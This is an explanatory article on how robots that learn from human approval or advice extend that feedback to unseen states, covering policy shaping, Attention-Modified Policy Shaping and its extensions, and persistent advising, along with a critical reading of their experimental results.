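# Similarity metrics for generalising human feedback to unseen states and actions

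## How a robot uses human approval, and why large state spaces leave gaps

Similarity metrics for generalising human feedback are rules for deciding how far a person's verdict on one robot action applies to situations, and sometimes to other actions, that nobody has judged. They are used in a branch of robot learning in which a robot improves by trial and error while a person watches and gives feedback, often by pressing a button for "good" or "bad". This feedback is useful because a person often sees at once that a movement is wrong, while the robot would have to learn this by causing damage. But it is hard to collect in sufficient variety. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which real people trained robots and listed this among the open difficulties; ten of the studies had fewer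 than 25 participants. A working robot therefore spends most of its time in situations nobody has commented on, and similarity metrics are one way to apply existing feedback to them.

### A cup on a table

Researchers usually write down a robot's task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states (descriptions of the robot's situation), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward (a number the robot receives after each action), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* that real robots satisfy this only roughly, but the formalism is still standard. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), on training a single controller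 across a fleet of robots, uses it. Its state is the robot's observation plus a written instruction such as "Make Tea", and its reward is 1 only when an attempt ends in success.

In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018), a robot arm pushes a cup across a table divided into a 6-by-8 grid. The state is the square the cup is on, and the actions are pushes north, south, east and west (the simulated version had a fifth action that ended the attempt). The robot gains 100 points for reaching the goal square, loses 1 for an ordinary push and loses 125 for pushing the cup off the table. The goal is on the edge of the table, so to succeed the robot must bring the cup to a square from which one wrong push would knock it off.

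Q-learning is a common way to solve such a problem. The robot keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state-action pair, that is, for every action a in every state s. The entry estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking the action there. After each push the robot observes the reward r and the new state s′ and corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

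The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a learning rate. Faulkner and colleagues set α to 0.1 and γ to 0.9. Suppose all entries start at zero. The first time the cup falls from a given square, the entry for that push drops to 0.1 × (−125), or −12.5. The first push onto the goal square raises its entry to 10. The entry for the push before it rises only when the robot passes that way again, and then by 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10), or 0.8. Values therefore spread backwards from the goal one square at a time.

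To choose an action, the robot gives each push a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is a constant that Faulkner and colleagues started at 0.5 and lowered gradually. With these settings, a single fall is enough to make the robot almost never repeat a push, because a Q-value of −12.5 beside three zeros gives that push a probability of about five in a trillion. But the robot has to experience the fall first, and the fall changes only one Q-value. On a 6 by 8 tabletop, 28 different pushes send a cup over the edge, and a robot that learns from reward alone has to discover each of them separately. Faulkner and colleagues also expected the opposite problem, that such a robot would come to avoid the edges altogether, even when the goal is on one.

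### From approval to a choice of action

A person watching the robot can shorten this process. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes guidance, which is about the next action, from feedback, which is about the action just taken. Approval and disapproval are feedback, and each applies to one state-action pair. Early methods converted approval into a bonus reward, and the designer had to set the size of the bonus by hand. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed treating the comment as direct evidence that the action was right or wrong in that state.

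Their rule follows from Bayes' theorem in a few steps. Let C be the probability that any one comment is correct, and suppose that before any comment an action is as likely to be good as bad. If the action is good, a comment is positive with probability C and negative with probability 1 − C. If it is bad, the two probabilities change places. Most of the terms then cancel, and the answer depends only on Δ, the number of positive comments on that action in that state minus the number of negative ones:

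P(good) = C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

With C = 0.9, the value that Faulkner and colleagues used, one approval gives 0.9, two give about 0.99, and one disapproval gives 0.1. One approval and one disapproval make Δ zero and give 0.5, the same result as when nobody has commented.

The robot multiplies this number by the probability from Q-learning and rescales the products to add up to one. If the four Q-values in a square are equal, each push starts at 0.25. One approval of the eastward push raises its share to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.375, while one disapproval lowers it to about 0.06. Disapproval has the stronger effect because each push without a comment keeps its neutral 0.5. However often a person approves of east, its share cannot pass 0.4 until somebody disapproves of another push or the Q-values become unequal.

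A state is unexplored if the robot has received no feedback on any action there. All four factors are then 0.5, and the rescaling removes them, leaving the plain Q-learning probabilities. If the robot has no experience of the square either, it is equally likely to choose any of the four pushes. On an edge square one of the four drops the cup, and in a corner two do. Feedback on other squares does not change these probabilities, however much of it there is. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues) notes more generally that policy shaping is almost identical to Q-learning where critique is scarce.

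In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version that assumes each state has exactly one right action. One approval of east then also counts against the other three pushes, and raises east from 0.25 to 0.75. The assumption is false on an open table, where a cup that has to travel north and east can go either way first. Cederborg and colleagues, and Faulkner and colleagues, both kept the milder formula. The choice makes little difference to the gaps, because the strict version is just as neutral where nobody has commented.

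The method works with feedback from ordinary people in the states that the feedback covers. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge short videos of the game Pac-Man, then let a Q-learner use the judgements over 1,000 games. On the harder of two boards, its average score rose from 354 without a teacher to 413. With a simulated teacher it reached only 372, apparently because the simulation marked every move outside its one stored winning strategy as wrong, while people approved of several strategies.

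The reliability C is a guess, however. Cederborg and colleagues set it at 0.7. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) reports that the feedback children gave while teaching a robot was correct 0.89 of the time on average in a game about parts of the body, and 0.74 in a grammar game. If the true figure is 0.74, two approvals justify a confidence of 0.89, but a robot with C fixed at 0.9 would assume 0.99. The formula also treats comments as independent, although Cederborg and colleagues conceded that a teacher who misjudges a pair once may well misjudge it again. A mistaken approval affects only one cell as long as the robot matches states exactly, but it spreads to neighbouring states once the robot extends approvals to them.

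### Counting the gaps

Even in a small table, where a patient teacher could in principle comment on every state-action pair, human feedback can leave gaps. The student research report *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping* (Sarraf and Short, 2024) uses a 7 by 7 grid and four pushes, which makes 49 × 4 = 196 state-action pairs. The table of Faulkner and colleagues has 192. Their participants watched a real robot attempt the task fourteen times and gave between 47 and 88 comments each. Even if every comment had addressed a different pair, the participant who commented most would have covered less than half of the pairs. People also don't comment on everything they see. The volunteers of Cederborg and colleagues stayed silent 30 per cent of the time, although their only task was to judge the moves.

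A jointed robot arm has too many states for a person to judge one by one. Kober and colleagues calculated that if each dimension of a state space has ten levels, n dimensions give 10^n states. Seven joint angles give 10^7 states. A robot that bounces a ball on a paddle needs the angle and velocity of each of its seven joints and the position and velocity of the ball in space, which makes 20 dimensions and 10^20 states, and its actions have another seven dimensions. A person who gave one comment every second without a pause would need 116 days to judge a single action in each of the 10^7 states, and about three trillion years for the 10^20.

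The problem is worse with camera images. A 64-by-64-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10^9864 possible values. Sensor noise or a change in daylight alters at least one pixel between almost any two exposures, so the exact image a person commented on almost never recurs. The controller in *Learning While Deploying* also takes an instruction as part of the state and outputs a block of consecutive actions at each decision, so both the state and the action have more possible values.

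These totals overstate the problem somewhat, since a working robot visits only a small fraction of the cells, though it seldom visits the same one twice. Research on exploration faced a similar problem. To encourage a learner to try new things, algorithms of the time counted its visits to each state, but as *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, most states in a large problem are never visited, so their counts stay at zero. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that such a learner treats every unvisited state as entirely novel, however closely it resembles familiar ones. The remedy was a generalised count, which is larger for states that resemble visited ones and is above zero even for some states the learner has never seen. Since Δ in the policy shaping formula is also a count kept separately for every state,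 it could be generalised in the same way.

According to *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), conventional guidance, whether demonstrations or binary verdicts, tends to be either hard to collect or poor in information. It uses relative feedback such as "more to the left" instead. Each comment then carries more information, but it still applies only to the state in which the person gave it unless some method extends it to other states.

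### What missing feedback does to learning

The most detailed measurements are several years old and come from small simulated tasks, so they are best treated as historical results. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) had a simulated teacher comment on only a fixed share of the state-action pairs. The tasks were a maze with four moves per square and an object-sorting task with eight possible actions. They ran 1,000 training sessions per condition and recorded how many steps the learner needed before it performed the task properly. The figures below give the 99th percentile of these step counts for the maze, which is close to the worst case.

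| Pairs that receive comments | Feedback only | Feedback and reward | Feedback and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 393 | 393 | 39 |
| 90% | about 11,000 | 605 | 42 |
| 70% | about 16,000 (414 sessions failed) | 9,904 | 55 |
| 50% | all sessions failed | about 14,000 | 78 |
| 30% | all sessions failed | about 19,000 | 148 |

Learning took nearly thirty times as long in the second row as in the first. Had one comment in ten simply gone missing at random, it should have taken only about a tenth longer. A likely explanation is that the gaps were permanent. In a square where the right move and some wrong move both lack comments, a learner that relies on feedback alone cannot tell them apart, however long it trains. If the gaps fall at random on a tenth of the pairs, that happens in nearly 3 per cent of squares with four moves and about 5 per cent of states with eight. The sorting task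 was in fact affected more. It took 503 steps with full feedback, but at 90 per cent coverage 784 of the 1,000 sessions never reached the standard.

Adding a reward allowed the maze learner to succeed at every level of coverage. This is less helpful for a robot with a cup, which must drop the cup and lose 125 points to learn about the edge from the reward. The last column of the table is more relevant because it shows what happened when the teacher also made a gesture for the correct move. The gesture was the same in every square that called for that move, but the teacher didn't tell the robot what it meant. The robot pooled what it had learned about a gesture across all the squares where it had seen it, and with comments on only 30 per cent of pairs it still needed just 148 steps. Pooling across states made up for most of the missing comments, though the teacher had to supply a gesture in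 every state.

Policy shaping itself degrades less abruptly as feedback becomes rarer, because the robot also keeps learning from rewards through Q-learning. Griffith and colleagues measured the gain over the same learner without a teacher, as a fraction of the highest possible reward. With a correct comment after every action, the gain was 0.77 in a miniature Pac-Man and 0.45 in the road-crossing game Frogger. With comments on one action in ten, it was at most 0.21 in Pac-Man and 0.16 in Frogger. On the simulated cup task, Faulkner and colleagues found that ordinary policy shaping earned an average total reward over 100 attempts of 6,446 when the simulated teacher watched throughout, 5,441 when it watched half the time, and 4,878 when it watched only 20 attempts.

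### Distance, kernel and the assumption behind generalisation

The cup example already involves some generalisation. The real robot of Faulkner and colleagues determined its state from which square its gripper was over. Two positions a few centimetres apart therefore share all their feedback if they are in the same square, and none if a line separates them. Dividing a space into cells is a crude way to judge similarity, and later methods try to judge it more finely.

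The usual tool is a metric, or distance. It assigns to any two states a number that is never negative, is zero exactly when the states are identical, and is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third state is never shorter than going directly. The number of pushes between two squares is a metric. A pseudometric also allows two different states to be at distance zero. If the state description included the cup's colour, a distance that ignored colour would be a pseudometric, and a sensible one for this task. Much of the literature uses "metric" for both.

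*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) describes two extreme metrics, and the useful ones lie between them. The identity metric puts every state at distance 1 from every other, which amounts to exact matching, so a new state gains nothing from feedback on old ones. The trivial metric puts all states at distance zero, so a single approval of "east" would apply everywhere on the table, including at the eastern edge.

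A kernel converts distance into likeness, which is 1 for equivalent states and falls towards 0 for unrelated ones. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance and σ sets how quickly the influence fades. With σ equal to one square, a neighbouring square has a likeness of 0.61, and a square two pushes away has 0.14. The simplest way for a robot to use these numbers would be to count an approval in nearby squares in proportion to their likeness. One approval of "east" then counts as Δ = 0.61 in the formula for an unexplored neighbouring square. With C = 0.9, the probability that the push is good there rises from a neutral 0.5 to 0.79. Two squares away, it rises to about 0.57.

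This is justified only if similar situations really do deserve similar approval. The assumption has an exact form, the Lipschitz condition. Write f(s, a) for the probability that a careful teacher would approve of action a in state s, and D for a distance between state-action pairs. The condition is that for some constant L,

|f(s, a) − f(s′, a′)| ≤ L × D( (s, a), (s′, a′) )

Approval changes by at most L per unit of distance. If f is 0.95 for some push and L is 0.1 per square, the same push three squares away has an approval of at least 0.65. At four and a half squares, the guaranteed minimum is 0.5, which is too low for the robot to infer approval from the original comment.

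Slivkins (2009), in *Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information*, wrote the condition over pairs in this way for the simpler problem of choosing which advertisement to show on a web page, with clicks in place of approval. A convenient distance between pairs is the distance between the two contexts plus the distance between the two actions, capped at 1. If every distance equals 1, the condition restricts nothing, and Slivkins uses this case to represent having no similarity information.

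The condition is written over state-action pairs, but it doesn't specify which parts of the pairs must be similar. A metric can compare states alone, so that approval of a push east on one square extends to a push east on the next square, but not to pushes in other directions. It can compare actions, so that approval of a ten-centimetre push extends to a nine-centimetre one. It can also compare whole pairs. A push north on the northern edge and a push east on the eastern edge are the same mistake, even though the squares and directions differ. A sum of separate distances for states and actions would place these two pushes far apart.

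Even with similarity, the amount of feedback needed grows steeply with the number of dimensions. If an approval holds for one cell on either side in every dimension, nine well-placed squares cover the 7 by 7 grid, and 36 comments are enough instead of 196. For the seven joints, with four positions needed per joint, the number of cells to cover for each action falls from 10^7 to 4^7, or 16,384. For the 20 dimensions of the paddling robot, the count is still about a trillion. The worst-case guarantee that Slivkins proves also depends heavily on the number of dimensions. For a few fixed actions and a two-dimensional context, halving the average loss per decision takes about 16 times as many decisions; with 20 dimensions of context and seven of action, it takes about 500 million times as many. These figures are pessimistic because the situations a robot actually meets may occupy far fewer dimensions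 than its sensors record.

The assumption can also fail on the smallest table. In a row that does not contain the goal, a teacher approves of pushing the cup east from one square before the eastern edge, since this brings it closer to the goal, but the same push from the edge square drops the cup. If f falls from 0.95 to 0.05 between these neighbouring squares, L has to be at least 0.9 per square, and with L this large an approval guarantees almost nothing even one square away. For the push north, f has a similar jump where the cup passes the row of the goal, though no danger is involved. Some L always satisfies the condition on a finite grid, so the difficulty is finding a distance under which L is small.

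Theoretical work has often taken the distance metric for granted. Le Lan and colleagues remark that work on several algorithms assumes well-behaved neighbourhoods and leaves specifying them to future work. *Nonparametric Contextual Bandits in an Unknown Metric Space* (2019) explains that Slivkins's algorithm depends on the metric, because rearranging the actions in the metric space can make the Lipschitz constant much larger even though the actions themselves are unchanged. Kober and colleagues briefly mention a further difficulty for robots, which is that even vastly different states can look alike through noisy and incomplete sensors.

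The cup example is easy to fix by adding ten units to the distance between two pushes whenever only one of them would send the cup off the table. An L of 0.1 is then enough again at the edge. But whoever adds those units must already know where the table ends, which is a large part of what the feedback was supposed to teach the robot.

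## Acting without supervision: approved actions and their extension to similar states

Standard policy shaping does not distinguish between a robot that someone is watching and one that is alone. Faulkner and colleagues objected with the example of a household robot that has an acceptable way of putting cups away but is still looking for a faster one. If it keeps experimenting after its owner leaves, it will probably break some cups. Under their algorithm, Attention-Modified Policy Shaping (AMPS), the robot experiments while a person is there to object and keeps to approved actions when the person is gone. AMPS has no special provision for states in which nobody has approved any action, and Sarraf and Short later tried to fill that gap using similarity.

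### Experimenting only under supervision

For each state, the robot lists the actions the teacher has seen it take there and the actions that have more approvals than disapprovals. While the teacher is watching, the robot in effect tosses a coin before each action. On heads, it considers only actions the teacher has not yet seen in this state, since these bring in new feedback. On tails, it considers only approved actions, which should take it to better parts of the table. When nobody is watching, it considers only approved actions. If no actions qualify, it goes back to ordinary policy shaping over all its actions. Otherwise, it chooses among the qualifying actions using the policy shaping probabilities, rescaled to those actions.

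Suppose that on some square the teacher has approved of pushing east once, disapproved of pushing west once and never seen a push north or south. The four Q-values are equal. Policy shaping chooses east with probability 0.45, north and south with 0.25 each, and west with 0.05. With the teacher present, AMPS is similar, choosing east with probability 0.5 and north and south with 0.25 each. With the teacher gone, AMPS excludes every action the teacher has not approved, so the robot always pushes east. If a push north would send the cup over the edge, the unwatched robot would drop it with probability 0.25 under policy shaping, whereas under AMPS this exclusion alone prevents the drop.

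AMPS also helps only on squares where the teacher has approved an action. The robot considers only the cup's current square, so an approved push can move the cup to one with no approved actions. There the robot falls back on policy shaping, and on an unexplored edge square it is as likely to drop the cup as a robot without AMPS. The algorithm also depends on knowing whether anybody is watching. Faulkner and colleagues fixed the periods of attention in advance and left detecting attention to later work.

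### Results on the simulated table and with people

In the simulation, the cup started five pushes from the goal. The simulated teacher approved of pushes towards the goal and disapproved of pushes away from it, and commented on 90 per cent of the actions it saw. Faulkner and colleagues ran each condition 100 times and added up the reward over 100 episodes, which gives the area under the reward curve.

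| Share of episodes with a teacher | Policy shaping | AMPS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,878 | 7,024 | 44% |
| 50% | 5,441 | 6,854 | 26% |
| 100% | 6,446 | 6,832 | 6% |

AMPS earned about the same reward in all three conditions. Its gain over policy shaping grows from 6 to 44 per cent because policy shaping gets worse without a teacher. AMPS did slightly better with a teacher present for a fifth of the time than with a permanent one, probably because a watched robot uses some of its pushes to try actions that nobody has judged yet.

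Faulkner and colleagues conclude that AMPS is safer as well as faster. The total reward is indirect evidence for this, because it combines falls with wasted time and they don't count falls separately. The robot loses 125 points for each fall and one for each ordinary push, so the gap of 2,146 points in the top row could mean about 17 more dropped cups, about 2,100 more pushes, or some mixture. AMPS probably reduces falls, since the robot avoids unapproved pushes when it is alone, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

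The study with people was much less conclusive. Fourteen volunteers supervised a real arm, but the researchers excluded four because of robot or human error. Each of the remaining ten worked with only one of the two algorithms. They commented for ten episodes, sat behind a curtain for five, commented for four more and then left the robot alone for one. The average total over these 20 episodes was −127 with AMPS and −181 with policy shaping, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.787). The robot was alone for only six episodes, so AMPS had little opportunity to help. The researchers then continued each robot's learning in simulation up to episode 150. AMPS scored 11,491 and policy shaping 10,103, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.085).

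The weaker result is more likely due to having only ten people, given how much early learning varies from run to run, than to an unrealistic simulated teacher. While they sat behind the curtain, the volunteers rated every possible push on all 48 squares, and their ratings closely matched the simulated teacher's rule.

In their discussion, Faulkner and colleagues proposed, but did not build, a similarity metric for large state spaces. With such a metric, the robot could choose actions similar to those a person had approved, and might act more safely in states it had never visited.

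### Calling the teacher back

Another remedy for a state with no approved action is to fetch the teacher. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, added this to AMPS; the first author had also led the original study. There are other criteria for when a robot should ask for help, but this one needs only the tally of comments. The robot asks if no action in its current state has more approvals than disapprovals, provided that a minimum number of actions has passed since its last request. Once the teacher has come, it behaves like a watched robot under AMPS. (The printed pseudocode has the condition backwards, with the robot asking where it already has an approved action. The explanation in the text, and the way requests died out during learning, both fit the version given here.)

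The simulated task was to sort four cups, two of each colour, into two boxes. Over 1,000 trials of 100 episodes, Active AMPS earned an average total of 8,881, which is 11.0 per cent more than the 8,000 of its nearest competitor, "AMPS Interval". It needed the teacher's attention for 18.7 actions instead of 184.7, or 89.9 per cent fewer. AMPS Interval is a variant of AMPS that calls the teacher at fixed intervals, here for every third action. The simulation did not include ordinary AMPS, in which the teacher decides when to look, although the abstract presents these figures as improvements on AMPS. The 89.9 per cent is therefore the saving over a robot that calls the teacher whether or not it needs to.

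The saving also depends on how small the task is. If cups of the same colour are interchangeable, there are only 36 ways to distribute the four cups between the boxes and the table. The robot soon has an approved action for each arrangement it commonly meets and stops asking. In one recorded run, this happened after 73 actions. If the states were camera images, almost every state would lack an approved action, so the robot would ask whenever the waiting period was over, as AMPS Interval does. To keep its advantage with images, Active AMPS would need to recognise when a new state is close enough to one the teacher has already dealt with.

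Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also tested the method with twelve people, who had to divide their time between teaching a real robot to sort cups and copying lists of words by hand. Each person worked with all three versions, and the robot took twelve actions with each, always starting from the same partly trained state. With Active AMPS, people copied 136 words on average, compared with 77 with ordinary AMPS, an increase of 77.5 per cent. They gave feedback on 3.0 actions instead of 5.8, or 48.5 per cent fewer. Both differences were significant. People copied 13.4 per cent more words with Active AMPS than with AMPS Interval.

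The robots learned equally well under all three versions, with average totals between 761.0 and 761.8 when the researchers continued the learning in simulation for ten episodes. This is weak evidence that the missing comments did no harm because, as Kessler Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge, twelve actions are hardly enough for any difference to appear. The evidence that the teacher saved time is stronger. It agrees with a review of 20 studies, *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, in which Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) concluded that the timing of human input matters more than its amount for robots that learn continuously while a person comments. They based this on three systems, however, and one of them appears from the description to be Active AMPS.

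### Two rules for unexplored squares

A robot that calls its teacher for help needs that teacher to be available. Sarraf and Short took up the other proposal, which is to use comments that people have already given elsewhere. Their undergraduate research report comes from DREU, which Lin (2024) describes in *Mentor and Student Applications to CRA-WP's DREU Program Due February 15* as a programme that matches students with a faculty mentor for a summer of research. Sarraf (2024), in *Summer 2024 DREU Project Site*, names Short, a co-author of both AMPS papers, as the mentor.

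Best Action and Similarity are two proposed rules for a robot that is in an unexplored state while nobody is watching. Under Best Action, the robot finds the action with the most approvals across all states. If that action is possible in the new state, the robot raises the action's policy shaping probability by 50 per cent. This amounts to using the trivial metric, since it doesn't matter in which states people approved the action.

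Each state has a binary description whose digits stand for predefined features. In a new state, the robot collects the states with similar descriptions, looks for an action that people approved in them, and raises the probability of that action by the same 50 per cent. In effect, this is a kernel with two values, 1 for states that count as similar and 0 for all others.

How far an approval extends then depends on the features, but the report doesn't list them or say how many digits must agree. Suppose the description had one digit for each edge of the grid, showing whether the cup touches it. On a 7 by 7 grid, all 25 interior squares would share a description, so an approval on any of them would extend to the other 24. Interior approvals wouldn't extend to squares along the edges, which is good for safety. But the digits don't encode the direction of the goal, so approval of an eastward push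 west of the goal would also apply east of it.

In the text, the chosen action's probability rises by 50 per cent, but both pieces of pseudocode return the old probability multiplied by 0.5. If four pushes start at 0.25 each, a 50 per cent rise gives the chosen push a share of 0.33 after rescaling. Halving gives it 0.14, which would make the robot less likely to choose the action people had approved. The multiplication may be meant to give the amount to add, and the program probably did raise the probability, since the rules did better than the baseline. The pseudocode also stops at the first action with any approval instead of finding the one with the most. Sarraf and Short list this among the things to change, so the name "Best Action" fits the intended rule better than the one they tested.

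### The grid experiment

Sarraf and Short tested each algorithm 15 times on a simulated task, pushing a cup from one corner of a 7 by 7 grid to the opposite one. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, failing to reach it lost 10, and every other push lost one. A simulated teacher approved of moves in the right direction and disapproved of all others. Each test lasted 50 episodes of up to 40 pushes, with the teacher present for the first five episodes and again for episodes 20 to 25.

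The mean area under the reward curve was 10.62 for Best Action, 8.04 for Similarity and 1.58 for AMPS. Sarraf and Short report p-values of zero for both rules against AMPS. If each run contributes one value, their means and standard deviations imply p-values of roughly 0.002 for Best Action and 0.03 for Similarity, so both differences remain significant, though the one for Similarity only barely. Best Action and Similarity did not differ significantly.

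It is hard to tell what these areas measure. The shortest route takes twelve pushes. The first eleven lose a point each and the last earns ten, so the best possible total for an episode is −1, as stated in the report. The total over 50 episodes should then be at most −50, but all three means are positive. Either the program used different rewards or the area is not a plain sum. Until that is clear, the ranking is more informative than the sizes of the gaps.

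It is also unclear what the baseline included. Sarraf and Short write that they did not implement the part of AMPS in which an unwatched robot chooses only approved actions, and used their two rules instead. They do not say whether their AMPS baseline had that part. If it did not, the baseline was close to ordinary policy shaping whenever the teacher was away, and the comparison leaves out the feature responsible for AMPS's gains in 2018. The baseline's poor performance suggests that the part was missing. On this grid, any unbroken chain of approved pushes leads to the goal by a shortest route, so a robot that keeps to approved pushes should do well after two rounds of teaching.

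The layout of the task makes it impossible to tell whether similarity helps. If the goal is in the north-east corner, a push north is right on 42 of the 48 other squares and wrong only on the six along the northern edge. A push east is likewise wrong only on the six along the eastern edge. Both rules also check that an action is possible before favouring it. If this check removes pushes that would leave the grid, neither push is available where it would be wrong. A robot that ignores its position and favours whichever of the two is available can then be right everywhere, and no similarity metric could improve on that.

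The table that Faulkner and colleagues used would have been a better test. Its goal is partway along one edge, so cups on opposite sides of the goal have to move in opposite directions. A rule that pools all approvals would be wrong on one side, but a rule that compares states could distinguish the two sides if its features included which side the cup was on.

Sarraf and Short then ran each algorithm on a real robot arm, again with the simulated teacher, and reported where the cup was at the end of episodes 7, 22 and 47. All three algorithms failed in episode 7, after the first round of teaching, and all three succeeded in episode 22, with the teacher present. In episode 47, the robot reached the goal with the two new rules but not with AMPS. They conclude that the robot learned the task with their rules but not with AMPS, though the evidence for this difference is a single late episode for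 each algorithm.

The improvement also came surprisingly late. Unexplored squares are most common after the first round of teaching, so a rule for them should help most then. In the simulation, however, the three algorithms performed comparably until the second round, and the new rules did better only afterwards. By then the teacher had watched about ten episodes of up to 40 pushes each, enough for up to about 400 comments on a grid with 196 state-action pairs, so few squares on the way to the goal may still have been unexplored. A count of how often the robot used each rule would help explain the timing, but the report does not include one.

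Sarraf and Short acknowledge several of the limits. They call for tests with human teachers, on other tasks, on larger grids and with more than 15 runs, and suggest replacing the binary features with the robot's positions to make harder tasks possible.

### Would the cup stay on the table?

The report's central claim is that a robot using these rules can choose safe actions in unexplored states without supervision. The experiments measured how quickly the robot learned and could not test this claim. In the simulation, the cup had no edge to fall from, and the worst outcome was that it didn't reach the goal. On the real arm, the gripper held the cup by its sides throughout each episode and released it only at the goal, so a wrong move took the cup to the wrong place without dropping it.

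Suppose the table had real edges, and one of the four pushes on an unexplored edge square would drop the cup. If the rule correctly favours a harmless push, that push has a probability of 0.33 and the other three have 0.22 each, so the chance of dropping the cup falls from 0.25 to 0.22. A 50 per cent bonus would therefore add little safety even with a perfect similarity metric, however much it sped up learning. On a square with an approved action, AMPS would reduce the chance to zero because it excludes all other actions.

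Best Action could also make matters worse. On the 6 by 8 table of Faulkner and colleagues, the push towards the goal's edge is right on 40 squares and would probably receive the most approvals. On the remaining eight squares, which lie along that edge, the same push drops the cup. Checking that the action is possible would not prevent this, because the robot is able to push the cup off the table. On an unexplored square of that edge, away from the corners, Best Action would raise the chance of a fall from 0.25 to 0.33. If the robot excluded all pushes except this one, as AMPS does, the fall would be certain. A robot can safely exclude actions based on similarity only if the metric separates edge squares from their neighbours.

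### Approvals that are wrong from the start

AMPS and its extensions assume that an approved action is good. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz point out that mistakes in feedback often follow a pattern. A teacher who does not know the joint limits of a robot arm may approve of an efficient path that takes the arm into an unsafe position, and will make this mistake only near the limits. Neighbouring states then share the error, so averaging over them does not remove it.

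A mistaken approval is more serious under AMPS than under ordinary policy shaping. If the teacher mistakenly approves a push once and the push then drops the cup, its Q-value falls so far that a policy shaping robot will hardly ever repeat it. An unwatched AMPS robot chooses only from approved actions, so if that push is the only one approved on that square, the robot will repeat it on every visit until the teacher returns and disapproves.

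As a remedy, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues propose checking comments against rewards. For each combination of state, action and comment, the robot records the highest total reward of any episode that contained it. It then scales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The scaled total is the robot's trust in an approval, and one minus the scaled total is its trust in a disapproval. In the simulated policy shaping experiments, the robot kept a comment if its trust was at least 0.35, reversed it at 0.05 or below, and ignored it in between. For example, if these totals ranged from −100 to 100, an approved action whose best episode had earned −95 would have a trust of 0.025, and the robot would treat the approval as a disapproval.

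They compared this filter with ten fixed settings of C, the assumed reliability of the teacher, in a simulated task of placing objects into bins. When the feedback was correct in 40 per cent of states, the filter beat all ten. When the feedback was correct in every state, the filter beat six and lost to three. Five of the ten settings correspond to a teacher who is wrong more often than right, so beating six is less impressive than it sounds. In a trial on a real arm, with a camera system as the teacher, the filter's advantage was not significant (p = 0.44).

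The filter needs completed episodes, so the robot may have to go through the harmful outcome before it discounts the approval that led to it. The filter has no totals to compare for a state the robot has never visited. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a robot could learn which states are similar and use this to predict where feedback is likely to be wrong. The metric would then have to group states by the mistakes people make when giving feedback in them, and people may make different mistakes in two states that call for the same action.

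## Storing advice and reusing it in similar states

Policy shaping and AMPS work with approvals. In a parallel line of research, the trainer instead gives advice by recommending an action for the robot's current state. Most robots that learn this way follow a recommendation once and then discard it. With persistent advising, the robot keeps the recommendation and can follow it again when the trainer is silent, but it has to decide whether its current state is similar enough to one it has advice for. Since 2021, researchers have tried exact matching, conditions written by the trainer, clusters of states, and encodings learned by a neural network. Francisco Cruz, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, co-authored the work on all four methods.

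### A table of past advice

The simplest way to store advice is in a lookup table with one recommended action per state. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* on the mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill of a valley must first back up the left-hand slope to gain momentum. They divided the state, which is the car's position and velocity, into 20 intervals per variable. This gives 400 cells, and the stored advice applies only when the car returns to the same cell.

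The "realistic" simulated trainer gave advice on 47.3 per cent of steps and recommended the right action 94.9 per cent of the time. Both figures come from a trial with people reported in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A learner that always followed its stored advice did better than an unassisted one for the first few episodes, but wrong entries then accumulated until the car could no longer build up momentum. Learners with this kind of memory collected about 255 recommendations per run from this trainer, so about 13 wrong entries may have been enough to cause the failure. The trainer advised only once on each cell, so it never corrected its mistakes.

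The remedy was to let old advice fade. Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, had proposed the rule for a robot that reuses its solution to an earlier task:

- with probability ψ, do what the old solution recommends;
- with probability 1 − ψ, follow the policy now being learned, including its occasional random actions.

In every episode, ψ started at 1 and fell by 5% after each step. In a simulated office, reusing the route to a goal in the same room raised the average reward to about 0.2. Reusing routes to very different goals kept it below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch. Reducing ψ during each episode therefore limits the damage from a bad match but does not remove it.

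Bignold and colleagues applied the same rule to stored advice, with the robot following it 80 per cent of the time at first and the probability falling by 5 per cent per episode. If each reduction is a multiplication by 0.95, the robot follows stored advice 39 per cent of the time after 14 episodes and 6 per cent after 50. This learner outperformed both the unassisted one and the one that always followed the advice. The probability falls at the same rate for correct and incorrect advice, so the method works only if the robot's own Q-values have become reliable by the time the advice loses its influence.

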